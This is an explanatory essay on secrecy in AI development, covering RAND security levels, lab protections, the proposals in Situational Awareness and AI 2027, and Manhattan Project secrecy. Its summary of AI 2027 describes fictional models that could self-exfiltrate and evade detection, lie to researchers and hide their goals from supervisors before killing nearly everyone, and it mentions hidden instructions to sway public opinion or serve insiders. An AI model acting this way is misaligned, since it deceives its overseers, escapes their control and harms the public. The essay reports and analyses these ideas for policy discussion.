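# Secret government projects in AI scenarios and the openness of commercial AI labs

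## What would it mean for an AI project to be secret?

In debates over AI policy, a "Manhattan Project for AI" is a program in which the United States government would direct the development of advanced artificial intelligence, as it did the atomic bomb in the 1940s. Forecasters have predicted such a program since 2024, and an advisory body to Congress has recommended one. The original project was so secret that its scientists and their families lived behind fences at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in a town that appeared on no map. Advanced AI today comes from companies that sell it to the public, publish some of their research, report to investors and lose staff to one another. How secret their work could become depends on which parts someone wants to hide and from whom, and some parts are much easier to hide than others.

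### What a frontier lab could hide

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. To train a model, the lab runs huge quantities of text and other data through a neural network on thousands of specialized chips, adjusting the network's internal numbers until it predicts the data well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Customers use the finished model over the internet without receiving a copy. The lab's staff use it too, along with unreleased models that the company is testing or has put to work internally.

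The adjusted numbers are the **model weights**. Anyone with the file that contains them can run the model, given enough computing power and the layout of the network, which may be possible to work out from the weights. RAND argues for guarding this file above all else because it captures the results of the money, data and know-how that went into training. RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief can also remove the safety training, as Lisa Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a cross-industry task force on AI security, pointed out in her talk *Security*. But the files run to terabytes, so defenders can notice a copy being taken more easily than a stolen document. Some developers publish the file, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download it, so nobody gains by guarding a particular copy.

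**Algorithmic secrets** are unpublished knowledge of how to train better models. They can be very small. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, describes a workshop where experts thought that even an idea as important as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Such ideas are also valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one model, while a stolen training method improves every model the thief trains afterwards, although it is useless without the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

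A lab can also conceal **the fact that a capability exists**. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had an unreleased model called "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and other work. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the model appeared more powerful than Mythos, the company's top model, and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. The risk report covered events only up to July 15, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), so the public picture was already about a month old. Even so, every competitor now knew that a stronger model was possible. That knowledge has some value even without technical detail, because a rival can be more confident that its own effort will succeed.

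The remaining kind of secret is a developer's **plans and scale**, meaning how many people and chips it has, what it intends to build, and by when. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak and hid its purpose from the outside world. Anthropic, by contrast, publishes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* with dated goals, in which it says it is plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

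### Whom it could hide it from

Four groups of people might want this information: rival companies, foreign states, the public, and legislators. A rival wants to catch up. A foreign state may want to catch up or to sabotage the work, and it has an intelligence service to help. The public includes customers, journalists and people who worry about the risks. Legislators write the rules and approve the budgets.

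Anything a company publishes reaches all four audiences, so telling only one of them requires a private channel. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI compete with one another but share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Legislators can write to a company and ask for more than it has published, but what they learn depends on the quality of the reply. Representative Greg Casar's office sent Anthropic a follow-up letter about incidents involving its models, complaining that the company's disclosures were themselves troubling because, by Anthropic's account, the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months.

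Anthropic's roadmap is secret only in part. The public version gives the goals and deadlines but withholds some of the detail from rivals and foreign spies. The company says the redactions protect its intellectual property and avoid telling attackers too much about its defenses. All full-time employees can read the full text, as can the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's public mission. This is looser than the secrecy at Los Alamos, since anyone who has read the full text can take a job with a competitor.

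### How governments and companies keep secrets

Governments start with classification, which legally restricts information to people with a security clearance. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes investigators spending months or even years checking a clearance applicant's criminal and financial records, sometimes also interviewing friends and relatives or using a polygraph. Under compartmentalization, even people with a clearance receive only the information their own task needs. Los Alamos kept its working groups apart and allowed scientists to discuss their work only with their closest colleagues.

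Highly classified work also needs a government-approved room or building, called a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF). SCIFs tend to have thick walls and armed guards, and their computers have no connection to outside networks. In some zones, people may not carry phones, USB drives or even fitness trackers.

A company has no power to classify anything. It relies on nondisclosure agreements with employees and on trade-secret law, which protects valuable information as long as the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it confidential. If someone breaks the agreement, the company can sue, and in serious cases prosecutors can bring charges for theft. A rival can still work out the same idea independently and use it. Day to day, companies depend mostly on access controls, such as passwords, permissions, logs of who opened which file, and rules that more than one person must approve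 a sensitive action. Governments use that last rule too. The National Security Agency began requiring two authorized people to sign off on high-risk tasks after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its files.

Both government projects and commercial labs can compartmentalize their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalization the central organizing principle for protecting algorithmic secrets. Thiergart agrees that labs need far better security but doubts that they can adopt the government's version. In her view, US clearances are too slow for the industry, and the extreme compartmentalization of most US programs would reduce productivity too much. By one measure, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come originally from China, and many of them might never pass a background check.

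### RAND's five security levels

People in the field mostly use a scale from RAND's 2024 report to discuss how well a lab is protected. It runs from SL1 to SL5, and each level describes the attacker that a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
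| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking and intelligence services | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. At SL2 a lab keeps its weights only on servers, in guarded data centers. At SL3 employees reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the lab runs a program to detect insider threats. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL5 could require disconnecting systems completely from outside networks. Thiergart argues that no lab can reach SL5 without coordination between industry and government.

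The scale rests on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 specialists, including government security staff and employees of frontier labs, about how feasible various attacks were for each type of attacker. They agreed much more about the weaker attackers than about states. RAND also describes the highest level more cautiously, saying that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. The scale is therefore least certain at the levels that matter most for a national project, meaning AI development that a government directs in its own facilities or through contracts.

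Sella Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, told AI Frontiers that protecting weights at SL5 would not mean putting an entire lab in a SCIF. Most of a lab's work requires no direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. The 2026 report, which Nevo co-wrote, extends the scale to algorithmic secrets and finds that the upper levels there would require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. The restrictions have to cover the researchers themselves because the secrets are in conversations, documents and people's heads. A company could therefore protect its weights and remain recognizably a company, but protecting its methods against a determined state would change how nearly everyone on the research staff works.

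### Where the labs stand now

In May 2025 Thiergart said that the labs' security levels were not publicly stated. She estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few beginning on SL4 and some well behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from spring 2026, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3 and adds that some of Anthropic's controls come closer to SL4. Neither estimate rests on a published audit. If they are about right, the labs are reasonably well defended against criminals and their own employees, but not adequately defended against a major intelligence service.

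Anthropic uses its own security scale, and its roadmap gives no RAND level. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) set out safeguards meant to keep model weights from thieves, mainly those without state backing. In May 2026 the company said it was skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, largely to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The prototypes did not have matching physical security. In 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework used RAND's levels, recommending SL2 to SL4 depending on a model's capability. These were targets and do not show what security the company had achieved.

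Public report cards on AI companies indicate very little about whether a lab could keep a secret. In the best known, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies, and Anthropic came first with a C+. None of the six graded domains covers the protection of model weights. The closest of the 37 indicators is whether a company pays outsiders to report vulnerabilities.

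### How the question arose

The idea of a secret AI project reached a wide audience in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. In one chapter, *The Project*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, whose core researchers would be at a secure location. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of mental work.

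That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea the first of the 32 recommendations in its annual report. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, quoted its call for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation was chiefly about money and speed. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, leading AI companies would have received long-term contracts and funding, a much looser arrangement than moving their staff to a site like Los Alamos. But the comparison also suggested secrecy, and The Washington Times (2024) described the model for the plan as the "secret World War II-era crash project".

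In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Rebecca Gibbons (2026) cites the remark in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* as one sign of how far nuclear comparisons have taken over the debate. In April 2025 a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, like Aschenbrenner a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional company and the US government draw steadily closer together. In both this scenario and Aschenbrenner's essay, the work begins at commercial companies rather than in a sealed state laboratory, and the government steps in later.

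## What do Situational Awareness and AI 2027 say about secrecy?

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner) is an argument, while *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story with an invented company and a chapter for every month of 2027. Both predict that the US government will become deeply involved in the most advanced AI work and that China will try to steal it. They differ on how much of the work stays hidden, and from whom.

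### How Aschenbrenner expects the project to begin

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control superintelligence, the term both works use for AI much smarter than humans. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) objects that the essay's early date for AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. The essay's date for the government project rests on the same assumptions, because Aschenbrenner expects officials to act only once AI has visibly become dangerous.

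*Situational Awareness* predicts that the US government will respond to AI as it did to Covid, late and crudely but on an enormous scale. In early 2020 New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. It predicts that AI will beat PhDs at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026 and start to automate software engineering and other office work by 2027 or 2028. Along the way, a frightening demonstration would convince Washington that AI was a decisive military technology. For example, an AI might help a novice make a biological weapon or hack critical systems by itself. It is also fairly likely, according to the essay, that the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs would help to set off the government project, which would be under way at some point between late 2026 and 2028.

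Aschenbrenner leaves the project's legal form open. The military might employ the researchers directly, but he expects "a more suave orchestration". The Defense Department could deal with the labs as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or the labs, the big cloud companies and the government could form a joint venture. The labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). He notes in a footnote that this would give private companies an unusually large role for weapons of mass destruction, since companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never hold a finished one.

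In *Situational Awareness*, the core team of a few hundred researchers would then move to a secure location. The discussion ends with "See you in the desert, friends" and suggests that the move would change their social lives less than one might think, because the same small circle in San Francisco already works together all week and socializes on weekends.

Aschenbrenner does not want to hide the project itself. In another footnote, he notes that Congress, and even the Vice President, did not know about the Manhattan Project, and adds, "We probably shouldn't repeat that here." He suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials. Congress would in any case have to find trillions of dollars for chips and power. He also wants to bring in Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries, and cites the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their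 nuclear work. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. After the most dangerous period, companies would return to developing civilian products, much as Boeing applied what it learned from building bombers to the 707 airliner.

The secrecy that Situational Awareness calls for covers the government project's model weights and algorithmic secrets, and is meant to keep them from foreign governments. Americans would know that the project existed, roughly what it cost and who ran it.

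### Why he thinks companies cannot do it alone

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction, but he also argues that a government project is the only sane option. Of his reasons, he discusses theft at greatest length. He thinks security alone would require a government project, because if a lab cannot protect its model weights, China gets a copy of whatever the lab builds and any lead disappears.

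Aschenbrenner also worries about who would give the orders. If superintelligence is the most powerful weapon in the world, he argues, a chief executive should not command it, just as a company should not command nuclear missiles. By then AI would be doing most of the lab's work, so an executive could misuse it without employees' cooperation. He trusts the government more because courts, laws and military norms have restrained it for a long time, whereas the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". This argument depends on Congress and the courts knowing about the project, so his footnote about Congress is important to his case.

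Situational Awareness also cites safety as a reason for a government project. Labs are startups with commercial incentives, and competition could push them to rush. The country might need to give up part of its lead to make sure a new system was under control, and competing labs would struggle to agree to that. Aschenbrenner thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for a year in which the situation changed every week. His last reason is rivalry with authoritarian states. He wants one organization that can pool Western researchers and chips, defend the data centers against sabotage, and stop other countries from building superintelligent weapons. He admits that he is not confident a government project would handle any of this competently.

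An earlier chapter of *Situational Awareness*, on security at the labs, argues that algorithmic secrets need protection years before model weights do. Stealing GPT-4's weights in 2024 would not have helped China much, it says. Weights become critical once a model can do AI research, because a thief could then run thousands of copies and catch up quickly. But researchers were already working out the methods that would produce such a model. The chapter estimates that these methods could be worth as much as 10 to 100 times more computing power, and predicts that without better security the labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

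Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness is scathing about security at the AI labs. It says that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with basically no background checks, and that staff talked about their work at parties. Aschenbrenner says friends told him that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them jobs. Much of this is hearsay, although he had worked at one of the labs himself. He also cites firmer evidence, a US indictment alleging that a Google engineer copied AI code into Apple Notes, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them without setting off an alarm.

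*Situational Awareness* argues that companies can keep secrets. Quantitative trading firms mostly manage to protect profitable ideas that someone could explain to a competitor in an hour. It says only dozens of people at a lab need to know in detail how a given breakthrough works, and the lab could vet and monitor them. Labs could adopt measures like these on their own, it says, and they would help against ordinary industrial espionage.

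They would not stop an all-out effort by China. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that even after a crash program run by the companies, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority. Only something close to a government project could get the odds down to single digits. The government can put employees through intensive vetting and threaten them with prison for leaking, and it has experience of defending against foreign intelligence services. His list of requirements includes:

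- data centers with no outside connections and the physical security of a military base, including the ones that run finished models
- research staff who all work in a SCIF
- clearances, regular integrity tests, constant monitoring and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave"
- strict compartmentalization, and approval from several people before anyone runs any code
- constant test attacks by the National Security Agency or a similar body

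Aschenbrenner's proposal to put all research staff in a SCIF goes further than Nevo's advice on protecting weights. But Aschenbrenner also wants to protect methods, and RAND's later report is closer to his view on methods.

Strict security would slow research, but Aschenbrenner argues that this is a problem for each lab and not for the country. A lab that accepts a 10% slowdown alone falls behind its competitors, so none will do it voluntarily. If every lab accepts it, the United States keeps 90% of its speed and its whole lead over China, which he considers better than working at full speed and having everything stolen. This argument holds only if the US lead is large and comes mostly from ideas that China could not find by itself. If Chinese labs would discover the same methods within months anyway, the United States would have slowed its own research for only a few months of protection.

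Aschenbrenner takes his historical precedent from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Enrico Fermi lost his temper at the idea but eventually held back his measurements of graphite, a material that can slow neutrons and so keep a chain reaction going. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and had no published result to check against, so they turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner calls this the mistake that doomed their project. If he is right, the example is a strong argument for secrecy but a weaker one for government control, because other scientists persuaded Fermi to withhold his result, and by Aschenbrenner's own account the full-scale bomb effort started only in December 1941.

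### AI 2027 before the theft

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next. Their website says that about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the story.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has about 3,000 employees in early 2026, and its security is at RAND's SL2, which protects against opportunistic hackers but little else. It is working toward SL3, while protection against states is "barely on the horizon". About 5% of the staff work on security, but they are mostly blocked from adopting policies that might slow research. The company uses its new model, Agent-1, to speed up its own research by 50%, and releases it once competitors have matched its previous model. According to a footnote, a gap opens between what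 the company has and what the public knows. Safety researchers had long warned that AI able to accelerate AI research was dangerous, and OpenBrain uses that warning to justify telling the public less.

In AI 2027, the Defense Department starts contracting with OpenBrain in late 2026 for cyber work, data analysis and research. OpenBrain announces the contract publicly but then avoids drawing attention to it.

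In AI 2027, real concealment starts in January 2027 with Agent-2, which triples the speed of OpenBrain's research. The safety team finds that if the model escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for not releasing the model. AI 2027 puts "dangers" and "responsibly" in quotation marks because the company also wants to keep the model for its own research. It adds in a footnote that more training is still improving the model, and that companies often take a few months to release a model anyway. At this stage, OpenBrain's commercial interests are enough to keep it quiet without a government order.

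In AI 2027, knowledge of what Agent-2 can do is limited to a "silo" of 250 people. Of these, 200 are from OpenBrain, including 140 who work on making the models more capable and 10 who work on alignment, meaning whether the models have the goals people intend. The other 50 are officials from the White House, the Defense and Energy Departments, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the government's AI Safety Institute. Several Chinese spies are also in the project, many of them unwilling, for instance because they have family in China.

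In AI 2027, OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the government in February, partly because officials might find out anyway and be displeased. A staffer gives the President a memo listing options up to full nationalization. His advisers, tech industry leaders, say nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs," so he only adds security requirements to the company's contract. The requirements come too late, and China steals the weights. OpenBrain detects the transfer and tells the White House, which sends military and intelligence staff to join the company's security team.

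### From clearances to the leak

By May in AI 2027, the officials are satisfied with the protection of the weights. According to a footnote, OpenBrain has closed many of the fast internet connections out of its data centers, so another theft of the same kind would take more than three months. The algorithmic secrets are still exposed, because OpenBrain's staff work in an ordinary San Francisco office and go to parties and live with employees of other AI companies.

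The contract now requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. Most employees get one in time. Some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their access or their jobs, as do some people sympathetic to AI safety, who are seen as potential whistleblowers. Losing these staff does OpenBrain little harm, since AI now does most of the research. This is probably the most important mechanism in the story's treatment of secrecy. Today a lab with strict vetting would lose a large share of its best people, but that loss matters less as AI takes over their work. The vetting still misses one spy, who is not Chinese and who keeps passing secrets to Beijing.

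In AI 2027, America's allies know less about OpenBrain's models than Beijing does. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but it defined deployment as release to outside customers, so the promise doesn't cover models it uses only internally.

In AI 2027, competition forces OpenBrain to disclose some of its progress in July, when other American companies release models close to what it had in January. OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of its latest model. In August the White House orders further cuts to OpenBrain's internet connections and wiretaps its employees, which catches the last spy. By then China has stolen the design of Agent-3 and the plans for its successor, but it is still moving at only half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips.

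Agent-4 arrives in September. Researchers find signs that it is secretly working against them and write a memo, which a whistleblower gives to *The New York Times* in October. The public learns that Agent-4 exists. Congress issues subpoenas, and allied governments realize that the Americans had been showing them obsolete models. The White House, which is also afraid of OpenBrain's growing power, expands the contract to create an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders who manage the project together. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs off after employees protest.

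In AI 2027, OpenBrain's secrecy fails twice. In February a foreign state gets the model weights, and in October the public learns from a leak about the AI's capabilities and dangers. The leak happens even though the security clearances introduced after the theft had removed safety sympathizers to prevent whistleblowing. After each failure the government takes more control, first over the company's security and then over its management.

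### The two endings

The story splits when the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4 inside the company. In the "race" ending, it votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain tells the public that it is adding safeguards, but it makes only a few quick fixes. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, which serves Agent-4's aims instead of OpenBrain's. Senior politicians, officials and military leaders get access to Agent-5 before the public does. By then the most important secret is Agent-5's real goals, which it hides from the people supervising it until it kills nearly everyone in 2030.

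In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, and OpenBrain vets several dozen outside alignment researchers and gives them access. This makes its team of experts five times larger and reduces groupthink. The larger team establishes that Agent-4 has been lying and shuts it down. This is the clearest case in either work of secrecy making a project less safe, because the people who could find the problem had lacked access.

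The same ending also concentrates power the most. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defense, to shut down the AGI projects of the five leading competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. AI 2027 calls this "soft nationalization" and says it works only because the companies' leaders cooperate: they accept token payments, do not sue, and join OpenBrain's new leadership. By December 2027 the project has security between SL4 and SL5.

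AI 2027's merged project comes closest to the one Situational Awareness predicts, and the public knows it exists. In May 2028 the President announces that superhuman AI has arrived, and OpenBrain releases a smaller version. According to a footnote, this version has undisclosed instructions to improve public opinion of AI. During the 2028 election the Vice President alludes to the Oversight Committee without giving details, and his opponent demands that Congress control the AI. The committee gives both major parties equal access to AI help, partly on principle and partly because a member might otherwise blow the whistle.

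AI 2027 also considers how a few insiders could exploit this much secrecy. They could slip hidden instructions into the AI's training so that it appeared to obey the company and the government while actually serving the insiders. Nobody does this in the story, because some potential plotters have scruples and others fear betrayal. Both an executive and a president are tempted by the idea in AI 2027, while Aschenbrenner worries mostly about executives.

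### China's closed zone

The only truly closed national project in *AI 2027* is Chinese. In mid-2026 the leadership starts to nationalize AI research around a fictional company called DeepCent. Companies share ideas at first, and by the end of the year they also share weights and split work among their data centers. The government builds a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a huge data center and highly secure homes and offices where the researchers will eventually live. More than 80% of China's new AI chips go there. By February 2027 the zone has no outside connections and strictly limits how information is shared inside it. American cyberattacks after China's theft of a U.S. model do no serious damage to it.

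China's development zone in AI 2027 looks more like Los Alamos than any American project in the scenario, but it does not show that a sealed project would win. DeepCent still depends on what its spies steal from OpenBrain, and it never overcomes its shortage of chips. In the slowdown ending, sabotage and the precautions against it slow China by 25%, and later by 40%. AI 2027 also points out that putting everything in one place made the project easier to protect but created a single point of failure. China cannot hide the zone's existence either, since American officials know enough to attack it and to plan strikes on Chinese data centers. The story includes no Chinese whistleblower or American spy inside the zone, so it does not show whether the zone would have kept its technical secrets.

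### Where the two accounts agree and differ

| | Situational Awareness | AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of government control | Between late 2026 and 2028 | Defense contract in late 2026, joint committee in October 2027 |
| Form | Defense contracts or a joint venture of merged labs | Contract with one company, with a merger only in the slowdown ending |
| People inside | A few hundred researchers | 200 employees and 50 officials in January 2027 |
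| Workplace | A secure site | A San Francisco office, at least until May 2027 |
| Hidden from the public | Technical details | Technical details, capabilities and signs of danger |
| Does secrecy hold? | It could, with government help | It fails in February and October 2027 |

Situational Awareness and AI 2027 both predict that the government will work through contracts and that only a few hundred people will be in the inner circle. Both also say that conversations among researchers are harder to secure than a file of model weights.

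*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* disagree most about what secrecy is for. Aschenbrenner wants it to preserve a lead, part of which he would give up for safety. In *AI 2027* the lead is never secure enough for anyone to give up any of it comfortably. When the safety team asks for a pause in September 2027, the company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. Secrecy also keeps out the experts who might have strengthened the evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend neither ending, although they think slowing down was a better choice than racing.

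Neither work is evidence that these things will happen. Aschenbrenner argues largely by analogy with Covid and the atomic bomb, and he calls the details of the project "a story for another day". Kokotajlo and colleagues say their forecast has much firmer grounding through 2026 than afterward, and that progress in 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster than they describe. Almost all of their material on secrecy is set in 2027. They are "not at all confident" even about the type of contract that ties OpenBrain to the Defense Department. Their story is more useful for its mechanisms, such as the narrow definition of deployment or the falling cost of vetting, than for its dates.

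### What the authors have said since

In July 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a year and a half to their median forecast for when AI could do all of a top engineer's coding work, though they still took 2027 seriously. That November, they added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates had been somewhat later. In December, they corrected a graph that they had generated wrongly. In the current text, the Defense Department "quietly but significantly" scales up its contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026, a slight change from the original, in which it began them then.

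None of these changes affects the silo, the theft or the leak in the plot. Kokotajlo also still argued that superintelligence was probably only a few years away, in an interview recorded in July 2026 (80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 2026).

Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund, also named Situational Awareness. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*, reported that the fund collapsed in July 2026 and returned with a $400 million bet. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a *New Yorker* profile by Stephen Witt that credits the essay *Situational Awareness* with several correct predictions, including that Chinese spies would target AI companies. The quoted passage does not list the government project among them, and Aschenbrenner predicted that project would come by 2028.

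Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, published *AI 2040*, a scenario that, unlike *AI 2027*, it recommends. In *AI 2040*, action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The parties to a deal let one another see all their AI research and accept that algorithmic secrets will spread as a result. The group also considered a version with tight security around algorithms, but it preferred openness, partly because outsiders could then have an informed debate about whether a new model was safe.

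## How well did past government projects keep their secrets?

On August 9, 1945, three days after the bombing of Hiroshima, *The New York Times* printed a claim by the US director of censorship that the Manhattan Project had been the "best-kept single secret of the war". History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* notes that the historian Alex Wellerstein has since documented many ways in which the secret got out. The project stayed largely hidden from Germany, Japan and most of Congress, but the Soviet Union had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb before the Americans tested one. Starting in the 1970s, GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, hid a discovery in cryptography for more than twenty years, but it gained little because outsiders soon made the same discovery.

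### Physicists censor themselves

Physicists tried to keep nuclear fission secret before any government asked them to. Scientists in Europe discovered at the end of 1938 that neutrons can split a uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, saw that if each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb could follow. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used letters and telegrams to reconstruct what Szilard did next. By early April 1939 he and a few friends had persuaded physicists at Columbia University to hold back their papers, and leading British physicists had offered support. Under the plan, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange results privately. Physicists would still send papers to journals to secure credit for their discoveries, but the journals would hold the papers unpublished.

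Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join the pact, and that one refusal was enough to end it. They had heard of it only through two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They doubted that everyone would keep to it and feared for their funding if others published first. A mistaken news release had also told them that Americans had already announced their main finding. On April 22 *Nature* published the French team's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany took the matter to their governments.

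The war made physicists more willing to keep their results secret. In June 1940, two physicists working at Berkeley published a paper in *The Physical Review* describing the first step toward making plutonium, without noticing its importance for a bomb. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors to ask that they send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what American scientists published on the subject, without any government official taking part.

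Breit also addressed authors' fear of losing credit by promising that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates, and editors kept the promise. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes letters from the spring of 1946 in which the editor of *The Physical Review* arranged to print 18 withheld papers and letters. Two of them, submitted in January and March 1941, reported the discovery of plutonium. Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan shared a Nobel Prize for that work in 1951, so the five-year delay did not visibly harm their careers.

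The most valuable thing the physicists withheld was probably Enrico Fermi's measurement of graphite, the example Aschenbrenner uses. According to Weart, the gap in the literature misled not only the Germans but also French, British and Soviet physicists, who passed over graphite at first. He is more cautious than Aschenbrenner about the effect, and says only that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

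The halt in publication was itself a clue to the secret work. *TIME* reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, and that *The Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because it could print so little new research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start one.

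There is little evidence for the claim in Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) that Stalin promptly took this advice. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*, nobody knows whether Stalin saw the letter. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the British and American bomb projects, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1995 that it was unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. By the time of the letter, Moscow had better information than Flerov, who could tell from the silence that someone was working on a bomb but not how. In October 1941 a spy in London had sent Moscow Britain's secret MAUD report, which concluded that a bomb was feasible, estimated how much uranium it needed and proposed a way to enrich it. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942.

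### General Groves's rules

President Roosevelt approved the full bomb project in March 1942 and asked for "absolute secrecy". Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data*, the companion collection to his history *Restricted Data*, that officials came to read this as an order to hide even the project's existence. The Army took over the project that year and put General Leslie Groves in charge.

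Groves considered compartmentalization the heart of security, and the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how he applied it. Engineers broke up factory blueprints so that no one could work out much from a single set, and managers split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. At a plant in Tennessee that used magnets to enrich uranium, officials gave workers a plausible but false account of the process and the product. In June 1943 Groves met the heads of the laboratories in Chicago and Los Alamos, and they agreed in writing which facts the two sites could share and which named people could share them.

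Many of the scientists hated compartmentalization. Szilard told Congress after the war that, without it, they would have realized 18 months earlier that they could produce enough uranium-235 for a bomb. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month. Groves believed that the policy made people more efficient by keeping them to their own work. Szilard and Groves both had positions to defend, and nobody can test how the project would have gone under looser rules. James Franck, a physicist who had worked on the project, is a more convincing witness because he saw some merit on both sides. He said in September 1945 that the Army had been right to be unrelenting, but that the policy had wasted talent and precious time.

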